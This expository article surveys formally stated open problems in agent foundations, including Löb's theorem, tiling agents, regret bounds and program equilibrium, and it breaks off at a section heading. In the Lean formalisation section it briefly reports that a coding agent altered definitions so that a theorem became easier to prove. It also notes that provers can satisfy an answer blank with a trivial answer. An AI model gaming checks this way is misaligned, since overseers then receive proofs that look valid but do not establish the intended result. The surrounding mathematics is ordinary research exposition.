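# Formally stated open problems in agent foundations and learning-theoretic alignment

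## What counts as a formally stated problem

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Most of the research is experimental. Researchers train models, test them and examine their internals. In the smaller, mathematical part of the field, researchers define an idealised agent, prove theorems about what such an agent can or must do, and state conjectures they have not yet proved. Many of these conjectures come from two overlapping programmes, agent foundations and learning-theoretic alignment.

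### Two research programmes

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goals, beliefs, self-reference and choice in an idealised reasoner. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that announced a technical agenda in December 2014 and later titled it "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers for the first agenda, which cover corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it), decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning by self-improving agents, realistic world-models and the learning of human values.

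The argument for the work was that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system more capable than its testers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compared the field with chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the game as a tree of positions that a program searches by backtracking. Nobody can search the whole tree, but from then on programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI has since turned to policy and communications, and *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team.

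Learning-theoretic alignment is the attempt to state and prove safety properties of agents as theorems about learning algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy set out its main agenda in a 2018 essay and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In an interview with Will Petillo, she described agent foundations as the broad question of what it means mathematically for an algorithm to be an agent. Her own agenda is one way to answer it, using statistical and computational learning theory, algorithmic information theory and control theory. Kosoy wants proofs of alignment to do what security proofs do in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure does not help a user whose password is a birthday, but it reduces the question of security to whether the assumptions hold.

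*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) poses eight open problems from logic, probability, algebra and geometry for mathematicians with no background in AI safety.

### The shared mathematics

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot stands in a hallway with two doors. One room adds 1 point per step to its score and the other subtracts 1 point per step, but the robot does not know which is which. Whichever door it goes through locks behind it. The world in which the left room adds points is called GoodLeft, and the one in which the right room does is called GoodRight. Kosoy uses the same structure to illustrate an irreversible step, which learning theorists call a trap.

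Each of these worlds is an *environment*, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Each is also a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states (hallway, left room, right room), a set of actions (left, right), a reward for each state, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

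A *policy* maps the history so far to the next action, possibly at random. Here the only feature of a policy that matters is the probability p that the robot goes left. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible course of events. A utility function assigns a number to each course of events, here the total points over N steps, and the policy's *expected utility* is the average of that number, weighted by probability. In GoodLeft, it is pN − (1 − p)N, or (2p − 1)N.

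*Regret* is the value the best policy would have obtained minus the value the agent obtains. The best policy for GoodLeft earns N, so the robot's regret there is 2(1 − p)N. In GoodRight it is 2pN. These sum to 2N for any p, so the robot's regret is at least N in at least one of the worlds. A regret bound is a guarantee that a single policy's regret grows more slowly than N in every environment of a given set, the *hypothesis class*. No policy can meet such a bound for a class that contains both GoodLeft and GoodRight.

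If the doors are unlocked, the robot tries the left room for one step, observes the reward, and then stays in whichever room gives reward. Its regret is 0 in GoodLeft and 2 in GoodRight, however long it runs.

A *Bayesian mixture* handles ignorance differently, by giving each environment a prior weight and treating the weighted average as a single environment. Suppose the robot gives GoodLeft a weight of 0.9. With locked doors, going left has an expected value of 0.9N − 0.1N = 0.8N, so the Bayes-optimal policy goes left. If the world is GoodRight, its regret is 2N, the worst possible. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises average value over the mixture, so it need not satisfy a regret bound, which must hold in each environment separately. Kosoy's agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which maximises expected utility under a mixture of all computable environments and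 gives simple ones more weight. That class includes pairs like GoodLeft and GoodRight, so AIXI has no regret bound over it.

The general theorem fails even when traps are excluded. In another example from Kosoy, an agent enters a password of n + 1 binary digits. A wrong entry sends it back to the start, and the right one leads to a state that gives 1 point per step. The environment takes about n bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about n + 1 steps, but an agent that does not know it needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to find it. This rules out a general regret bound of the form of a polynomial in the description length and travel time, multiplied by the running time to some power below 1. A theorem would need a narrower class of environments or a weaker bound.

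All of this takes the utility function as given. The usual argument that a rational agent has one is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Write L ⪰ M when the agent likes L at least as much as M. The axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ⪰ M or M ⪰ L, or both.
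- Transitivity: if L ⪰ M and M ⪰ K, then L ⪰ K.
- Continuity: if L ⪰ M and M ⪰ K, then the agent is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and K.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that L ⪰ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M. The function is unique up to a change of zero point and a positive change of scale.

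The support for the axioms is uneven. Levine gives the standard defence of transitivity, which is that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade round the cycle and end up poorer. Kosoy treats the theorem as evidence for expected utility rather than proof, and puts more weight on the body of theory that expected utility supports. Completeness matters most for what follows, because some designs for agents that accept shutdown drop it. Completeness rules out preference gaps, which are different from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between a book and a lamp will prefer the book plus a coin to the lamp, but an agent with a preference gap between the book and the lamp may still have no preference.

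### What an automated prover works on

An automated prover is an AI system that searches for a proof of a given statement. Its input is a file of definitions and a theorem with a blank where the proof should go. A proof assistant, such as Lean, then checks the result. The claim about locked doors looks like this in Lean, with regret averaged over the N steps:

```lean
import Mathlib

def regret (p : ℚ) (goodLeft : Bool) : ℚ :=
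  if goodLeft then 2 * (1 - p) else 2 * p

theorem locked_doors (p : ℚ) (h0 : 0 ≤ p) (h1 : p ≤ 1) :
    ∃ goodLeft : Bool, 1 ≤ regret p goodLeft := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The `def` line defines a function, `regret`, that takes a rational number p and a true-or-false value `goodLeft` and returns a rational number. The next line sets the regret to 2(1 − p) if the world is GoodLeft and 2p if it is GoodRight. The `theorem` line names the claim and lists its assumptions, that p is at least 0 and at most 1. The claim, which follows the colon, is that there is a world in which the regret is at least 1. The word `by` opens the proof, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet.

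The prover has to replace `sorry` with a proof, which here has two cases. If p is at most one half, the regret in GoodLeft is at least 1; otherwise, the regret in GoodRight is at least 1. The kernel, the small program at Lean's core, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

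The kernel does not check that the definitions mean what their author intended. The formula for `regret` above contains a calculation done by hand; a stricter file would define states, transitions and policies and derive the formula from them. If somebody changed the first branch to the constant 2, Lean would accept a one-line proof of the theorem, but the theorem would no longer be about the doors. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a project proposal on the funding site Manifund, reports that the coding agent Claude Code changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The project keeps the statements in a target file and the proofs in a solution file, and uses a tool called Comparator to check that the two match, but the proposal acknowledges that no robust tool checks the definitions themselves. *Formal Conjectures* (2025), a public collection of unproved statements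 in Lean, relies on human review to check definitions, with plans to run the prover AlphaProof periodically to find statements that were formalized incorrectly.

### Three grades

Open problems vary greatly in how much work remains before a prover can start. A problem is *ready as stated* if every term in it has a published definition and a proof or refutation would settle it. It is *ready after a choice* if it becomes a theorem statement once somebody fixes a convention, such as a proof system or a class of environments. It is *not yet a statement* if it needs a definition that nobody has supplied.

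Löb's theorem can illustrate both of the ready grades. It applies to theories, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a theory proves □P → P, where □P is the sentence "P has a proof", then it also proves P. A natural further question is how long the proof of P has to be. To make this precise, we can fix a written list of axioms and inference rules for Peano arithmetic, fix a coding of formulas as numbers, and count length in symbols. The question is then whether P has a proof of at most 1,000(k + |P|)² symbols whenever □P → P has a proof of k symbols, where |P| is the length of P. The 1,000 is arbitrary, but the question is ready as stated because either answer would be a theorem.

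Levine poses the problem more generally, leaving the solver to fix the proof system and coding. That version is ready once the solver has made this choice, which affects more than the constants. The sentence □P has to contain the code number of P, which is exponentially longer than P if written as a string of successor symbols, one for each unit, but not if written in binary. Two people who made different choices here could therefore prove different bounds, both correct.

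A conjecture can be ready as stated and still be false or uninteresting. Kosoy ended one part of the 2023 agenda with a conjecture about how far an agent's behaviour determines its utility function. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function in places far from anything the optimal policy does. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", since one can change the utility after an action that the agent never takes. (A robot that always goes left in GoodLeft is still optimal if the right room gets worse.) Another commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* then offered a counterexample to a variant. A prover given the original text could have correctly refuted it without addressing the question Kosoy cared about.

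The request for a good theory of counterfactuals is not yet a formally stated problem. The robot's transition rule specifies what would happen if it went right, even when it goes left, because whoever wrote down the environment supplied that information. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an agent that is itself part of a deterministic world, where it will take exactly one action, and what would have happened if it had taken another. Their test case is an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Neither player can physically affect the other, yet both must make the same move, so a counterfactual that changes one player's move and holds the other's constant describes an impossible situation. Perfect copies clearly move together, but it is less clear whether a program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it makes the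 same choice only 98% of the time. Stating this problem in Lean would require a definition of "counterfactual", and finding that definition is the research. A prover could derive consequences from a candidate definition, for instance that an agent using it should cooperate with a copy, but people would still have to judge whether the candidate is the right one.

Many of the items that Soares and Fallenstein label "technical problem" have this form. Such problems can become formal. For example, their agenda asked how to assign probabilities to unproved sentences, and logical induction later supplied a definition that people could prove theorems about.

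A checked proof or disproof settles a yes-or-no conjecture, but for a problem that begins with "determine", someone must also decide before the search begins what form of answer counts. The answer to Levine's length question, "Determine the least overhead" in Löb's theorem, is a function. *Formal Conjectures* writes such problems with a second blank for the answer, and its documentation warns that a prover can fill that blank with a trivial answer. If the problem is to find which numbers have a certain property, the prover can answer "the set of numbers with that property" and prove the equation in one step. For Löb's theorem, the prover could name the function "the least overhead" and prove that it equals itself. Lean would accept both. The practical remedy is to put a specific formula into the statement, as with 1,000(k + |P|)² above, or to ask for an upper and a lower bound that differ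 by at most a stated factor.

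## Löb's theorem and agents that trust their successors

By Löb's theorem, a theory proves □P → P only if it proves P. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so it cannot prove that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable.

### The theorem and its proof

T ⊢ A means "T proves A". The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and for stronger theories such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

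- Necessitation: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Iteration: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P), so L amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Now suppose that T ⊢ □P → P.

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → P), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P), by necessitation on line 1 and then distribution twice.
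3. T ⊢ □L → □P, because iteration supplies □□L.
4. T ⊢ □L → P, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. T ⊢ L, by the other half of the equivalence.
6. T ⊢ □L, by necessitation, and therefore T ⊢ P, by line 4.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this sentence, it proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

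The argument works for any □ that obeys the three rules, including when □ means "the agent knows that". The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has "whatever is known is true" as an axiom, so once it contains sentences like L it proves everything. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of belief also become inconsistent, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

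### The tiling problem

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked when an agent that chooses actions by some rule will build a successor that uses the same rule. They called this tiling because the rule repeats over time, like tiles across a floor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this problem from a harder version in which the successor must also be more intelligent than its builder.

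An agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because an agent that could would already be as smart. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named Vingean reflection. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they study agents that use proofs because the usual framework of expected utility maximisation does not account for this limit, and a proof can cover actions that nobody has listed.

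Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, model such an agent in two parts. After each observation, a *suggester* proposes an action, together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of a *fallback*, such as doing nothing. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can therefore conclude that the agent does at least as well as the fallback, without having to trust the suggester.

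Suppose the proposed action is to build a successor with the same design and the same theory T. Call an action *good* if it is at least as good as the successor's fallback. (Assume that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one.) The first agent then tries to prove the following in T:

1. Whatever action b the successor takes, either b is the fallback or the successor has a valid proof in T that b is good. This follows from the successor's source code.
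2. If b is the fallback, it is good by definition.
3. Otherwise "b is good" has a proof in T. To conclude that b is good, the agent needs □(b is good) → (b is good).
4. The agent does not know which b the successor will choose, so it needs this for every b.

By Löb's theorem, T proves the implication in step 4 for an action only if it already proves that the action is good. So T would have to prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the new fallback would be the worst of all possible policies. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The designer justified the first agent by this same argument, but the agent cannot repeat the argument inside T.

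The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, faces the same obstacle and a second one. It must prove that a rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Because it cannot prove its own theory consistent, it cannot rule out that the unchanged machine would accept a faulty proof and happen to choose the best possible plan. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than continuing unchanged.

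### What goes wrong if the agent simply trusts itself

By Löb's theorem, a theory T that includes the axiom "whatever T proves is true" is inconsistent. The *procrastination paradox* shows how an agent using such a theory might behave. The agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press or wait, and it presses by default. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press or have a proof that waiting is just as good. If such proofs are always right, the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting now is fine. The agent reasons this way at every step and never presses the button.

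An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it defaults to pressing. The Löbian obstacle protects the agent in this example, and any workaround must preserve that protection.

Discounting removes this failure. If pressing is worth 1 now and 0.9 a step later, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thought one could probably prove optimality for discounted utilities in general, but was less sure that we want discounted utilities. Discounting implies that, for some finite t, a civilisation that lasts t steps is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

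### Weaker theories, and one theory with a counter

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for each formula φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can start a chain of three successors.

- The first agent considers a successor that uses T₂. Unless this successor takes its fallback, it has a proof in T₂ that its action is good. T₃ contains the axiom that what T₂ proves is true, so the first agent can prove that the successor's action will be good, even if that action is to build another agent. It builds the successor.
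- The T₂ agent approves a successor that uses T₁ by the same argument, with its own axioms about T₁.
- The T₁ agent approves a successor that uses T₀.

The chain stops at T₀ because T₀ has no axiom about itself. The last agent could still approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic, since ZFC proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, but that successor would be weaker still. Fallenstein and Soares give a version that starts at T₇ and allows seven rewrites. A designer can start higher but has to fix the number of rewrites in advance, and every successor can prove less than its builder. For example, T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, which T₂ does not prove.

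Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories (theories that prove only true statements) in which each theory proves that the next is right about claims of the form "for every time t, ψ(t)", where a program can check ψ(t) for any given t. For example, ψ(t) could be "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". This class excludes claims such as "the button is pressed at some time". If each theory also had an axiom of trust in the next for claims of that kind, every agent in the button example could prove that a later one presses the button, so none of them would press it and the theories would have proved something false.

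Discounted rewards fit the restriction because the rewards after any given step are worth at most the sum of the remaining discount factors. A comparison between two infinite totals therefore becomes a claim about every finite stretch of time. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapted a similar tiling proof to environments described by causal graphs with a specific structure, and simplified the proof's conditions.

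*Parametric polymorphism*, which comes from the 2013 work on tiling, uses the same theory for every agent in the sequence. A simplified version adds to Peano arithmetic a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and, for each formula φ, the axiom "if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". An agent takes an action only if the theory proves that it leads to no harm for κ steps. A successor that starts one step later acts on the same kind of proof, so by the axiom its action leads to no harm for κ − 1 steps. If the first step is also harmless, there is no harm for κ steps, so the agent can approve a successor with exactly its own theory.

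The axioms are consistent. They hold trivially when κ is 0. If they hold when κ is n, then so does everything the theory proves, which is all that the axioms require when κ is n + 1. But whatever the agent infers from a successor's proofs holds only up to κ, and the agent cannot even prove that κ is positive. If it could, it could also prove □φ → φ for every φ that does not mention κ, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

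A less ambitious option is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a second agent that thinks but does not act. The first agent then has to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than giving general permission to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean protecting parts of its source code from rewriting.

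### Tiling without proofs

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this fact to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent's response to some other observation. They aim to show that the agent never strictly prefers such an action to its best ordinary action.

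The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If the environment responds only to what the agent does, and not to how it decides, self-modification gains nothing over a policy that produces the same behavior without it. This proves tiling in a line or two, but it doesn't address how an agent can trust its successor, because no later self makes its own decisions.

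Version 1.0 chooses a response to each observation separately. Its response π(o) is the action a that maximises E[u | π(o) = a], the expected utility given that the agent responds to o with a. This can lead to a suboptimal policy. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red, so it would have a reason to modify itself. A tiling theorem for version 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

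The main theorem considers an action m, taken at observation o, that forces response b at another observation o′.

1. The value of m equals the value of an action that looks like m from outside, given that the agent responds to o′ with b anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. That is at most the value of the best pair of responses to o and o′.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the agent expects to get if its response to o′ is "whatever belongs to the best pair", without knowing which response that is. The paper calls this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
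4. The agent knows how it makes decisions, and expects its own choice at o′ to be that response. The condition in step 3 therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary action at o.

The proof also assumes that a modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications. Step 3 serves the same purpose that "whatever T proves is true" served for the earlier agents. Demski and colleagues liken it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it nearly violates the principle behind Vingean reflection.

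It is also unclear what beliefs could satisfy the theorem's assumptions. An agent that knew all its own expected utilities would be certain of its choice, so the expected utility of any other action would be conditional on an event of probability zero. The agent therefore has to be uncertain about its own calculations, and the theorem does not include a model of that uncertainty.

The follow-up paper *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens step 3. If the agent's estimate in that step falls short by at most ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average shortfall tends to zero.

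In exchange, the follow-up needs a new assumption, that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other. Without it, the agent can want to modify itself, as an example in the follow-up shows. Action a earns 0.9 with the first response at o′ and 0.2 with the second, while action a′ earns 0.8 and 0.1, so a is better whichever response occurs. But if a goes with the second response and a′ with the first, a earns 0.2 and a′ earns 0.8. The agent would then want a modification that took a and forced the first response, because that would earn 0.9. The follow-up can drop the assumption if the agent meets a weaker condition that it can check itself, or if the agent must explore.

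An average error that tends to zero still allows occasional large errors, as long as they become rare. This is a weak guarantee for self-modification, because a single bad rewrite may be irreversible.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

Real AI systems do not act on proofs, and MIRI conceded in 2015 that they were unlikely ever to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It defended the model as the best one available for abstract reasoning about successors. Fallenstein and Soares added that a self-improving system would probably use formal logic when it wanted very high confidence in some property of a successor's code. They also pointed to a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities and is subject to almost the same procrastination paradox. This is good evidence that the paradox does not depend on using proofs. The case that the Löbian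 obstacle also remains without proofs is weaker, given Armstrong's observation.

Some systems now require proofs before they change themselves. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs in which a person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change with supporting evidence, and a small trusted checker, called the gate, accepts or rejects the change. One example is an interpreter whose rule for applying functions can be changed. The gate accepted a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because it came with a Lean proof that it extends the language without altering what was already there. The gate rejected a change that would double every numerical result. The gate's own policy can be changed only through another gate one level up.

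Lean's kernel stays fixed throughout, so this system never has to prove that the kernel is sound. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about the tiling agenda, argued for research on this general kind of AI, in which the learning algorithm has a fixed upper level and everything below it can become very powerful. On that view, the obstacle matters mainly for systems that improve themselves to superintelligence. This seems right about the proof-based version, where Löb's theorem causes trouble when an agent wants to replace the checker with one at least as strong. A designer can avoid the problem by forbidding such replacements, but then the checker never improves.

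### Open questions

None of the open tiling questions is ready as stated.

- Is there a rule by which an agent approves every clearly safe successor that uses its own theory, and never approves endless delay? Fallenstein and Soares left the search for a fully satisfying solution open. This is not yet a statement, because "clearly safe" has no definition, and the known constructions each satisfy a different partial one.
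- Does the main theorem of Demski and colleagues still hold if a self-modification can change k responses instead of one? They expect that the limit can be loosened considerably. The question is ready after a choice. Their assumptions refer to pairs of observations, and somebody has to fix the versions for k + 1.
- Is there a decision problem with a self-modifying action, and a state of belief, for which all the assumptions of that theorem hold and every conditional expectation in them is defined? To exclude trivial answers, two ordinary actions should differ in expected utility. This is ready after a choice of formalism for an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs.
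- Can UDT 1.0 tile when the agent is uncertain about the results of its own computations? Demski and colleagues conjecture that it can, given some version of two conditions: that the expectations of A and B add up to the expectation of A + B, and that belief in a general claim carries over to its instances. This is not yet a statement, because "some version" leaves the conditions open.
- Which equations between programs survive when a program can modify its own interpreter through a gate? Amin poses this in general terms. An exact version asks whether there are two programs, different in more than the names of their variables, that remain interchangeable in every context after any sequence of admitted changes. Mitchell Wand showed that in one setting without a gate there are none. The question is ready after a choice of language and admission policy.

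## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successors in general. It also allows two programs that can read each other's source code to cooperate in a game where standard game theory predicts they will not.

### Program equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play once, the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own, is for both to defect.

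In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, but so are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each CliqueBot gets 2, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 0. CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against a version of itself with different formatting.

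*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

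1. PA ⊢ □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof. In the same way, PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The proof never compares the two source codes, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages.

FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. PrudentBot adds a second test, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since doing so would prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

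### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may have to search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that check whether each string of up to k characters is a proof. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

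The budget k can change the outcome. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because even the simple proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters. CupodBot(10⁹) finds that proof and defects.

DupocBot is a bounded FairBot, but the proof above does not apply to it directly, because a proof may exist but be too long for DupocBot to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let S be a proof system and p(k) a statement with a parameter k, such as "two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate". Suppose S proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold k̂. For DupocBot, f(k) = k.

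The argument works because a general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing out k, which takes about log k symbols.

1. Choose a smaller budget g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that S can verify a proof of g(k) symbols well within f(k) symbols. By the diagonal lemma there is a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
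2. If ψ(k) has such a proof, S can verify that it does, and combining the two gives a proof of p(k). For large k this fits within f(k), so p(k) is true by the assumption. S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k.
3. That was one general proof, so each ψ(k) has a proof of about log k symbols, which is less than g(k) for large k. S can prove this too, and p(k) follows.

"Fast enough" means that f(k) outgrows the number of symbols needed in S to verify a proof of about log k symbols. If that number is polynomial in the proof's length, f(k) = k is more than enough.

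### The gap that GPT-5.6 Sol found

In July 2026, Levine had Anthropic's model Claude Fable generate about 200 pages of open problems overnight and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check them. While checking a problem about the length of proofs in Löb's theorem, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on July 28.

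Levine uses the term "internal domination" for the condition that a proof must establish. This points to a flaw in the 2016 hypothesis, which requires only that f grows fast enough. Steps 2 and 3 take place inside S, so S must also be able to prove that f grows this fast.

This matters because the 2016 theorem is false as stated. For a counterexample, let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. Since S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so f grows fast enough for the theorem. S also proves that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true, because if p(k) were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. By the theorem, S would then prove that p(k) holds for all large k, and so prove its own consistency. That contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

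The natural fix is to require that S proves the growth condition. DupocBot meets this requirement because S can easily prove that k grows faster than any power of log k.

The theorem asserts, outside S, that the threshold k̂ exists as an ordinary number, so k̂ cannot be infinitely large. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, had raised the related worry that it might be, because the axioms of PA also hold in non-standard models, which contain infinitely large "numbers". These models do explain the counterexample. In some of them, an infinitely large number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and f drops to 0 there, so S cannot prove that f keeps growing.

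### A proof system with a symmetry

Critch and colleagues left the proof system open and listed conditions it should satisfy. One is that checking a proof inside the system takes a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues fix a system S, which consists of PA, two constants for the actions C and D, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, in either order. A proof's length is its number of symbols.

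For this system they prove a weaker bound on proof checking, a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, because the argument only involves checking proofs that are very short compared with k. Two copies of DupocBot(k) therefore cooperate for all sufficiently large k.

They also settle what happens when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), which Critch and colleagues had posed as an open problem. The argument swaps the two actions throughout:

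1. Exchange the constants for C and D in every line of a proof in S. The result is still a proof, and it has the same length. The axioms of PA do not mention the constants, and the extra axiom comes in both orders.
2. Exchange C and D in a program's code, including in the statement it searches for. By step 1, the new search succeeds exactly when the old one did.
3. Exchanging the actions in both programs therefore exchanges the actions they play.
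4. DupocBot and CupodBot are each other's exchanged versions. Exchanging the actions in both has the same effect as swapping the players' seats, so the two programs must play opposite actions.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. Since two DupocBots cooperate for large k, it also explains why two CupodBots defect, which is surprising because CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot.

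The proof depends on how S refers to programs. A sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the constants would leave that number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that contains the two constants, so exchanging the constants in a program's name gives the name of the exchanged program. With ordinary code numbers, the two searches might need proofs of different lengths, and step 2 could fail.

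Löb's theorem also settles an asymmetric matchup. DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". This conditional is true whenever DIMCID defects, because its premise is then false. A proof that DIMCID defects could therefore be extended by a few symbols into a proof of the conditional, which would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID(k) defects for large k, whatever the opponent. This contradicts an earlier statement by Critch and colleagues that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

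### Proving that a search fails

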